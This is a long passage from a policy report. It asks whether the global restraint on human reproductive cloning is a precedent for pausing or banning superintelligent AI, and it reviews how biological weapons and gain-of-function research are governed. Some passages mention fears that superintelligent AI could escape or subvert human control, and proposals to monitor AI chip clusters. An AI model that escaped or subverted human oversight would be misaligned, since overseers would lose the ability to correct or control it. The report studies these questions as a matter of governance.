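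The Assembly settled for a declaration, adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that sees an embryo as a human life can read this as a call for a total ban, while one that doesn't can read it as a call to ban cloned babies. The United Nations record of the debate shows that countries were not divided over cloned babies. Britain, China, India and France said they opposed reproductive cloning or wanted it banned, but they voted against the text, as did Japan. Norway, whose own law forbids both reproductive and research cloning, also voted no, because the text lacked a consensus. The British delegate blamed the "intransigence" of countries that would not let others permit research. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a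 small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, tried again. Its working group recommended a treaty in 2008, more dialogue in 2009 and a treaty or moratorium in 2010. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, now thought one premature. The agency's committee of independent experts dropped the matter in 2011, partly because it decided only by consensus, which in effect gave each member a veto. The committee recommended a binding ban in 2015, this time with support from government representatives, but by 2017 UNESCO had taken no step towards drafting one.

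There is no binding worldwide moratorium on human cloning and no US federal ban, though people often assume that both exist. McCook's article in *The Scientist*, *UN bans reproductive cloning*, explains that the UN declaration isn't binding, but its headline suggests the opposite. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* cites the US Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003 as if it were in force, but it was one of the bills that died in the Senate.

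The number of national bans is also uncertain. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* reports an early UNESCO count of 21 explicit bans, plus eight countries that interpreted older laws as forbidding the practice. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46, while the same organisation's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, which discusses a 2010 proposal, mentions "some five dozen" countries. None of these counts is recent, and the total depends on whether one includes regulations like China's. Even five dozen would be less than a third of the UN's 193 members.

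### Was it simply too difficult?

Technical obstacles prevented human cloning for most of the period. When people began announcing plans to clone a child in the late 1990s, nobody could reliably grow a cloned human embryo. Eggs fused with donor cells divided a few times and died. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed success in 2004, but investigators found by the end of 2005 that he had faked it. A few teams later grew cloned human blastocysts, but none obtained normal stem cells from them until 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon succeeded, partly by adding caffeine to the culture medium. His group had by then used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning experiments.

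Getting from an embryo to a healthy birth is a separate problem, and the closest available evidence on how hard it would be in humans comes from monkeys. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes the first success, which Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China reported in January 2018. They transferred 79 embryos made from the cells of a macaque fetus, and two healthy infants were born. The team also used cells from an adult macaque, which is closer to what copying a living person would require, but both infants born from those cells soon died. In 2024 a group that included Sun and Liu reported in *Nature Communications* that a cloned rhesus monkey had survived for more than two years. The placentas of earlier clones had often developed badly, so the researchers moved the inner cells of each cloned embryo into the outer layer of an ordinary embryo, which then formed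 the placenta. They started with 113 cloned embryos and transferred 11.

| Animal and year of report | Embryos transferred | Pregnancies | Live births | Survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1997 (Dolly) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhesus monkey, 2010 | 67 | 1 (lost at day 81) | 0 | 0 |
| Macaque, 2018, fetal cells | 79 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaque, 2018, adult cells | 181 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, 2024, replaced placenta | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

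Embryos made from fetal macaque cells produced two births from 79 transfers, or about 2.5% each. If human embryos did as well, a clinic would need to transfer about 90 to have a 90% chance of at least one birth, since 0.975⁹⁰ is roughly 0.1. About seven pregnancies would result, and four or five would fail. At the rate for adult cells, the same number of embryos would produce about 11 pregnancies and probably no surviving child. Nobody knows whether humans would do better or worse than monkeys, and the 2024 result is a single birth. But on these numbers, no ethics committee would approve the attempt, even where cloning was legal.

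Money would be less of an obstacle. One of Mitalipov's procedures produced a stem cell line from nearly one egg in five, so 90 embryos might take several hundred eggs. His laboratory paid donors up to $5,000 each, so at ten eggs per donor the eggs would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Surrogates would add much more, but a rich client could afford both. Biology explains very well why nobody cloned a child before 2013, and fairly well why nobody has done so since. Greely is puzzled that nobody is known to have tried since 2013, which biology doesn't explain.

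### Clonaid, Zavos and the limits of enforcement

Two groups of would-be cloners put the rules to a test of sorts. The Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens commanded it to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997. Clonaid ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped the work. It then moved to the Bahamas and in December 2002 announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. By 2004 it claimed 14 such children. It never allowed an independent DNA test, and hardly anyone believes the claims.

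The FDA's intervention shows that a government can shut down a cloning laboratory without a specific law against cloning, but this achieves little once the cloners move abroad, as they did to the Bahamas. Nobody had the power to settle whether Eve existed. A Florida court considered a petition to appoint a guardian for her, but dropped the case in January 2003 after Clonaid's director testified that the baby was in Israel. Comparing DNA from the child and the supposed donor would have been easy, but no international body could demand the samples.

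Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori, two fertility doctors, announced that they planned to produce a clone within two years. Both later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither reported a birth. In 2009 Zavos told the *Independent*, a British newspaper, that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women in a country he would not name, without a lasting pregnancy. There is no proof that he did. If he did, no authority prevented it, and biology is enough to explain the failure. At the success rate for embryos cloned from fetal macaque cells, 11 transfers would produce no baby about three times in four.

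These episodes are weak evidence that enforcement works. People disbelieve Clonaid because it offered no proof at a time when the best laboratories couldn't do what it claimed, not because an inspector checked its claim. A cloned child would look like any other, so we know only that none has been discovered. A secret cloned child is unlikely, but national bans include no system for finding one.

### The scientists who could have tried

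The better evidence for restraint comes from scientists with the necessary skills. By 2013 Mitalipov's group had cloned human embryos, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. As far as anyone knows, none of them transferred an embryo to a woman. Oregon, where Mitalipov worked, had no law on cloning, so fear of state law can't have stopped him. But the FDA's letter did apply to him, and he would have risked his funding and reputation by attempting a transfer.

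Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 national science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning while asking governments to allow cloning for stem cells. Scientists had a selfish reason as well as a moral one to support the ban, since a cloned baby might have led legislators to outlaw stem cell cloning too. Professional norms like this work best when only a few established teams have the skill to break them and those teams have a lot to lose. Clonaid, which ignored the norm, probably lacked the skill to clone a person.

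Professional norms can still fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose embryos he had edited, despite wide condemnation of such editing, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one, and his case suggests that professional disapproval would not have stopped every ambitious scientist if cloning had been as easy.

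Public revulsion is harder to separate from the other causes. Most people find human cloning repugnant, which helps explain why so many parliaments acted. But some people were also indignant about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) when the first IVF baby was born in 1978. IVF met the needs of millions of infertile couples, and most of the objections faded. Few people have ever had a comparable need for cloning.

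### Who would want a clone?

Greely mentions two groups who might want human cloning: parents grieving for a dead child, and rich people who would like to copy themselves. Both groups still exist. Companies clone dogs and horses for paying customers, so some people clearly want genetic copies, but the market is small. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, which are far safer. Cloning also offers governments very little, because an army of clones would take about twenty years to grow up and would need the same training as other soldiers.

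Greely would like to think demand is weak because people understand that a clone would not bring anyone back, but he doubts it because he has seen little sign that the public listens to experts. He calls the lack of attempts "a real mystery". Low demand and high danger together may explain more of it than he suggests. A grieving couple might pay for a procedure with a good chance of producing a healthy child, but not for dozens of failed attempts.

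Demand for research cloning was much stronger until a substitute arrived. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into *induced pluripotent stem cells*, which behave much like embryonic ones, and a year later he and James Thomson's group did the same with human cells. The method needs no eggs or embryos, and the cells still match the patient. Wilmut announced in 2008 that he was moving away from cloning. The new method doesn't explain why nobody cloned a child in the nine years before it existed, and it doesn't produce a baby. But it drew researchers away from the only field whose routine work would have made reproductive cloning easier, which helped ensure that few people could do it. Some research cloning continued, as Mitalipov's 2013 results show.

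The same cells have exposed a weakness in the bans. Researchers have cloned mice without nuclear transfer by injecting induced stem cells into embryos with twice the normal number of chromosomes. Such an embryo can form a placenta but not a living pup, so the pup grows entirely from the injected cells. Many laws define cloning as nuclear transfer and would not cover this method. The bioethicist Bernard Lo and his colleagues proposed banning the transfer to a uterus of any embryo genetically nearly identical to an existing or earlier person, however it was made. The ban would last until there was persuasive evidence of safety and society had agreed to allow cloning, so it is a moratorium in the terms used here.

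### Wait, or ban everything?

Richard Epstein, an American law professor, thought in 1998 that governments should do neither. His *A Rush to Caution* argues for "watchful waiting". He distinguished safety objections to cloning, which are temporary because techniques improve, from religious and moral ones, which would justify a permanent ban. He thought neither kind showed why a ban had to come at once. He started from a presumption that people are free to act, and he expected the unforeseen effects of hasty laws to do more harm than good. Clinton's commission had proposed a ban lasting three to five years, which he considered an eternity in biotechnology. Epstein did not claim that cloning should always be legal or that the US Constitution protected it.

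Events have supported this argument fairly well. The United States passed no federal ban, and no clone appeared there. Laws that define cloning as nuclear transfer are becoming outdated, as he might have predicted. But waiting is safe only if somebody notices an attempt in time, and Clonaid's history gives little confidence that somebody would. The people harmed by a first attempt would include a child who could not have consented. The United States also did more than wait, since the FDA had said it would refuse permission, and it acted against Clonaid.

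The Witherspoon Council, by contrast, wants the law to forbid the creation of any embryo for research. It regards the distinction between reproductive and research cloning as spurious because both create a human embryo. It also argues, on practical grounds, that laboratories that learn to clone better embryos for stem cells bring cloned children closer. BioEdge's *US bioethics group calls for cloning ban* also reports the council's arguments that induced stem cells have weakened the medical case for research cloning, and that Americans should legislate while they still agree that cloning children is wrong, because respect for personal autonomy may erode that agreement.

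The practical argument has some force. The work on monkey embryos led to better human ones, and a ban on making embryos is easier to define than a ban on what people do with them. But the demand for a total ban is also one reason neither Congress nor the United Nations managed to outlaw cloned babies. Refusing the narrow ban is consistent for someone who believes that an embryo has the moral status of a person, but someone whose main concern is to prevent cloned children should have accepted it.

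### How much credit the rules deserve

Until 2013, the rules against human cloning had almost nothing to prevent. From then until 2018, scientists could clone a human embryo, but no cloned monkey had survived. There has been good reason to think that an attempt might succeed only since 2018, and even now it would probably mean many lost pregnancies. Ordinary medical regulation would forbid a procedure that dangerous even if no country had ever passed a law on cloning.

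The rules may have had a larger indirect effect. Limits on funding and on payments for eggs made research on human embryos slow and expensive, and scientists often complained about the shortage of egg donors. Without those limits, they might have reached the results of 2013 some years earlier. But the US National Institutes of Health also supported related work, awarding more than three dozen grants between 1991 and 2004 for cloning-related research on monkeys and other primates. The bans also made it harder for reputable clinics to offer cloning, though the danger would have kept most of them away.

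Biology and weak demand therefore probably did the most to prevent human cloning, followed by professional norms, while rules specific to cloning played a small part. This is a judgement, because the causes all pushed in the same direction and there is no way to test what would have happened without one of them. Their relative importance could also change. The 2024 monkey suggests that at least part of the technical barrier can be overcome, and if cloning ever became about as safe as IVF, the bans would have to stop people who had both the means and a reason to try.

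## Does the cloning case show that AI can be paused?

The best-known use of cloning as a precedent for AI is in a footnote to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It says, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." The footnote lists four: human cloning, human germline modification (heritable genome editing), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly) and eugenics.

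### The letter and its examples

The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested applying the pause to training runs above a compute threshold, and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

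No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, whose largest version used more compute than GPT-4 by outside estimates. Musk announced his own AI company in July. The letter had more success as publicity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites 2023 polling in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause. Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people anyway.

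The four examples in the footnote have little in common. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning indefinitely. A Chinese scientist broke the norm against heritable editing in 2018, and Mother Jones (2026) describes a project that is building a case for editing embryos, which every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts. The US government suspended funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and resumed it three years later. Eugenics was a set of policies rather than a technology, and American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people before they gave it up. None of these cases involved competing companies agreeing to stop for six months. When the institute addressed whether there was a precedent, it named the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for gene-splicing after a voluntary halt, and didn't mention cloning. Asilomar is a better match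 for the letter because the halt was short and the research resumed.

A short pause can also turn into a long one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. Before the three months were over, the government decided to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. Nobody knows how to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a frontier AI system is safe, so a pause that required such proof before it ended could last for decades. Cloning is therefore a more natural precedent for prohibiting superintelligence than for pausing six months to write safety rules.

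### A weak argument and a strong one

Advocates mostly bring up cloning to answer the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. In 2019 Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes this in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) and replies that no one has cloned a human "even though it’s been technically possible for over a decade".

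Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, makes the same point in TheBlaze's *MIT professor’s 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*. He calls the claim that AI is unstoppable "the number one psy-op trick in the book" and cites cloning as something people can do but don't. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he also says that safety standards in biotechnology ruled out dangerous practices such as human cloning while leaving room for life-saving discoveries. He thinks safety standards could do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

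The cloning argument has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form goes like this:

1. Scientists are able to clone a person, or nearly able.
2. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done it, and no world government was needed to prevent it.
3. So a technology can be possible and still not happen, even without a world government.

The serious version of Altman's claim is that people will build whatever is possible and brings large gains. A single exception would refute the broader claim that everything possible happens, whatever the reason for the exception, but few people believe that. Cloning is evidence against the serious version only if somebody was strongly tempted to clone a person, and the most likely reasons there are no human clones are that cloning was too difficult and dangerous and that hardly anyone wanted it. Lovely's "over a decade" is also a high estimate of how long human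 cloning has been feasible. Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, but nobody reported healthy monkeys cloned from body cells, the method that produced Dolly, until 2018.

Other advocates defend the weak conclusion without mentioning cloning. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points to the bans on chemical weapons and the nuclear treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, cites the same kinds of treaty in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and adds that Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they fully materialised, giving its IVF standards as an example. But the first IVF baby was 12 years old when Parliament passed its IVF law in 1990. The weapons treaties are better evidence, because governments wanted those weapons and some had used them.

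To support the weak argument, a precedent only has to show that people can delay a technology, not that they can stop it for good. Lovely accepts that someone may build AGI eventually, and says it matters greatly whether this takes five years or a hundred.

In its strong form, the argument is about a taboo, a shared conviction that respectable people do not do a certain thing, backed by law and professional disgrace:

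1. A taboo is a main reason why nobody has cloned a person.
2. A similar taboo could form around the most advanced AI.
3. AI has no feature that would break such a taboo where the one on cloning held.

The first premise is doubtful, since professional norms probably did less to prevent human cloning than biological obstacles and weak demand did. Even if it is true, the argument still depends on how closely AI resembles cloning.

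### Would a taboo on AI hold?

In a 2023 online debate about an indefinite AI pause, a sceptic argued that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because training keeps getting cheaper. A supporter thought a strong enough taboo would suffice, and asked how many human clones had been born in a world without a police state. The sceptic answered that several well-funded companies were already trying to build AGI, which had probably never been true of cloning, and that AGI offered a larger and earlier reward. The sceptic added that others could copy AGI once someone had trained it, so one rich person who broke the taboo might end the pause.

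The supporter replied that a ban would at first need to cover only very large concentrations of chips, and that people might become disgusted by AI once it controlled robots that could do their jobs. But the supporter conceded that winning agreement before any disaster was a "massive problem", like asking for a global lockdown in December 2019.

The sceptic is right about the money. Microsoft alone invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and investors have put far more into AI since. AI also earns money while it is being developed. A laboratory that cloned human embryos could not have offered customers a baby until the whole procedure worked, while an AI company can sell each model and use the income to develop the next.

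The two cases differ just as clearly in military value. Cloning offers an army almost nothing, whereas Hunt concedes that the major powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence for a decisive advantage. He answers that no country wants to lose control of its own military systems, which could happen if it used superintelligence this way. That risk is a good reason to avoid a system nobody can control, but a weaker reason to avoid one that is slightly better than a rival's and still seems to obey orders. A government may not know in advance which of the two it is building.

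Public opinion gives the strong argument more support. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a US poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes Vice President J. D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop". Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) links new bills in the United States and Britain to fears that AI will escape human control.

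But people who find cloning repugnant don't need evidence of danger to oppose it, while people who fear superintelligence may change their minds if each new model proves useful and does them no harm. Objections to IVF faded in that way. Many of those who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence also use chatbots, so the taboo would have to apply to a system nobody has seen but not to the similar ones they use every day.

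Lawmakers face the same difficulty. A ban on reproductive cloning can prohibit a single act, the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus. The British bill on superintelligence, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, instead targets a capability. Its definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Before training a model, a developer can't be sure whether it will have that ability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a related objection to an American bill, arguing that today's systems already fit what its sponsors say they want to prohibit. A compute threshold would be clearer, though compute is only a rough guide to danger.

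Violations would be easier to detect in AI than in cloning, at least for now, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a child. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines how governments could use this. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips to ensure they go only there, and restrict research that makes AI more capable or lets developers spread training across many sites. Such a system might work, but it would be closer to nuclear safeguards than to the cloning bans, because it would not rest on a taboo. It would also restrict research more tightly than the cloning bans do in countries that allow research cloning.

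Only a few groups have the skill to clone human embryos, and only a few companies can train frontier models. A taboo is easier to maintain when few can break it, but even a few developers may be too many if all of them are tempted. Suppose each has a 5% chance per year of breaking the taboo, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one breaks it within five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. With ten, it is about 92%. Cheaper training would increase the number of developers, and if one succeeded, the others would be more tempted to follow.

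Unlike a taboo on superintelligence, a taboo on cloning can also survive being broken. If someone secretly cloned a child, the rest of the world would be in no danger, and governments could punish the people responsible and carry on, as China did after the first gene-edited babies were born. If the advocates are right about superintelligence, the first violation might leave nobody able to punish those responsible. A taboo on superintelligence would therefore have to prevent every violation, and even the taboo on cloning may not have done that.

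Together, these differences defeat the strong argument. A moratorium might still happen without a taboo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a moratorium is in a state's own interest if the expected harm from losing control is high enough relative to the other stakes. On that view, governments have to believe that the danger is real and threatens them, but they don't have to find AI repugnant.

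### Technologies that nobody built

Cloning is one of many technologies that people could have developed further but didn't. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, surveys dozens of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some were only delayed. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments deliberately gave up others. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began also ended without a bomb.

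Maas argues that people underestimate how often states decide against building a weapon. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the designs that were rejected. Those who do remember these designs tend to assume that they were never feasible, and that states would otherwise have raced to build them. Maas accepts that many projects ended because they looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. But he also finds a few cases in which governments held back because of the risks, a treaty, their international standing or public pressure.

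Some of his examples show only that one organisation stopped. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network, but other countries built the internet anyway. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", and companies now sell systems far more capable than anything it produced. These cases support the claim that a delay is possible, but they are poor evidence that a worldwide ban could last.

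Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He names three features that made it easier for a country or company to give up a technology on its own: a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. All three seemed to him absent or weaker in AI, and he thinks AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. He wrote this in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Public aversion has probably grown since then, but so have the profits and the number of companies competing for them. Maas concludes that restraint is worth studying as a backup strategy, but that its history offers no reliable blueprint.

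### Resisted temptations and the missing failures

We can learn little about AI from a technology that nobody badly wanted, so the research group AI Impacts looked for cases with a real temptation. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but chose not to pursue it because of concerns about harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* presents three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger and a longer list of candidates that AI Impacts has not investigated. The longer list includes human genetic engineering, but reproductive cloning is not on that list or among the case studies.

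| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements, and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards, which rarely approve them |

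AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social norms can be powerful, especially when regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might have lost its standing in medicine and even gone out of business. Regulators also have reason to refuse approval, because the public blames them for failures and gives them little credit for successes. An AI regulator in the same position might also resist commercial pressure. But norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

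AI Impacts mainly questions who would have collected the gains. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more from an earlier approval, and nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. So the gain that someone actually gave up may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since utilities sell the electricity, but the norms against it are local. Italy banned it while France built dozens of reactors.

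Both collections also suffer from selection bias. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching for technologies that someone seems to have resisted. This is a sensible way to study how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because the failures aren't listed. Thirty successes would be much more impressive out of 60 attempts than out of 3,000. Maas's point about forgotten designs suggests that many successes are missing too, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the missing failures.

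Sceptics of a ban also choose their examples selectively. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a critique of Miotti in Persuasion, uses railways, aviation, radio and nuclear energy to argue that clear government standards work best when they keep costs low for producers. Societies decided to allow all of these technologies.

A fair estimate would start with a group of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Nuclear weapons programmes come close to such a group, because scholars count every state known to have explored a bomb. Of those 31 to 38 states, ten built one, so roughly seven in ten stopped short. That rate is high, but it measures how far the bomb spread after the United States had built and used it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building the first one.

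The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Lovely also cites, may be a better precedent than cloning. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies in many countries made these chemicals profitably, yet every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. But manufacturers could sell substitutes that did the same job. Lovely hopes that specialised AI for medicine and climate research could continue while governments slow the development of AGI. It is uncertain whether specialised AI could replace AGI commercially, because companies hope to sell a single system that can do almost any job.

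## How is dangerous biotechnology governed now?

Biotechnology already has most of the kinds of restraint proposed for AI. A treaty bans biological weapons, funding agencies attach safety conditions to research grants, and dozens of countries prohibit heritable genome editing. Since 2024 a group of scientists has also asked colleagues not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. None of these arrangements has inspectors like the IAEA's, so their record gives some idea of how much restraint is possible when hardly anyone checks compliance.

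### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 countries bound by it and no independent body to inspect them. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, which the treaty defines by their purpose. The definition, reproduced in NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), covers microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their type and quantity have no protective or other peaceful justification. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.)

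This wording is still useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but it is hard to enforce. Vaccine developers need dangerous microbes, so finding one in a laboratory proves little. Tracking quantities, as inspectors do with nuclear material, doesn't help much either, because microbes multiply.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed on its territory. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States seemed to lose nothing by accepting a treaty without inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories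 and on unusual outbreaks, but many don't submit them.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed the weapons it banned. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The treaty's own procedures played almost no part in exposing it.

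In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection is partly right, since a visitor to a vaccine plant may see nothing unusual. But the first nuclear safeguards were also weak, and governments strengthened them after Iraq evaded them, whereas the Convention had no such system to strengthen.

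Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group. One reason, according to Littlewood and Lentzos's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), was that Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine that year of biological weapons activity. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations support the draft under discussion, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

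When the August 2026 session ended, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole text fails, and delegates had put off some of the hardest questions, such as when consensus should be required. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

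The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help countries with peaceful biology. Even if members agree to all of it in December, no inspectors would be sent out. On verification, the draft mostly sets out what members should discuss next, and the results go to a review conference in 2027.

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software can't create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare information. Such a system would resemble the IAEA's database of public sources, which is useful but can't replace access to a laboratory.

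Despite these weaknesses, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that their spread was also limited because they are unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. He exaggerates when he writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, since Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the Second World War and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. The Soviet programme also shows that a major power can badly want such weapons. But most states were probably content with a treaty nobody could verify because the weapons had little military value.

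### Research hazards

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to delay certain gene-splicing experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

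About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the halt with a scale that matched precautions to estimated risk. Ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough for the safest experiments. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a version of this scale a condition of its grants. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence grew that most gene splicing was safe.

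The halt was easy to keep because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all of them depended on public money, and scientists could expect to resume work within a year or so. Scientists also had reason to fear that politicians would write stricter rules if scientists didn't write their own. But the NIH could bind only the institutions it funded, and companies followed its rules voluntarily, a gap that remains in American policy on research hazards.

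Gain-of-function research has been harder to settle than gene splicing was at Asilomar, because scientists disagree about whether some of the experiments should happen at all. At Asilomar they disagreed about precautions, but nearly all of them wanted the work to go ahead. In 2011 two teams reported altered bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, which suggested they might also spread between people. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The US suspended funding from 2014 to 2017, but the disagreement continued. Supporters say the research helps them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics say the benefits are small and a single escape could start a pandemic.

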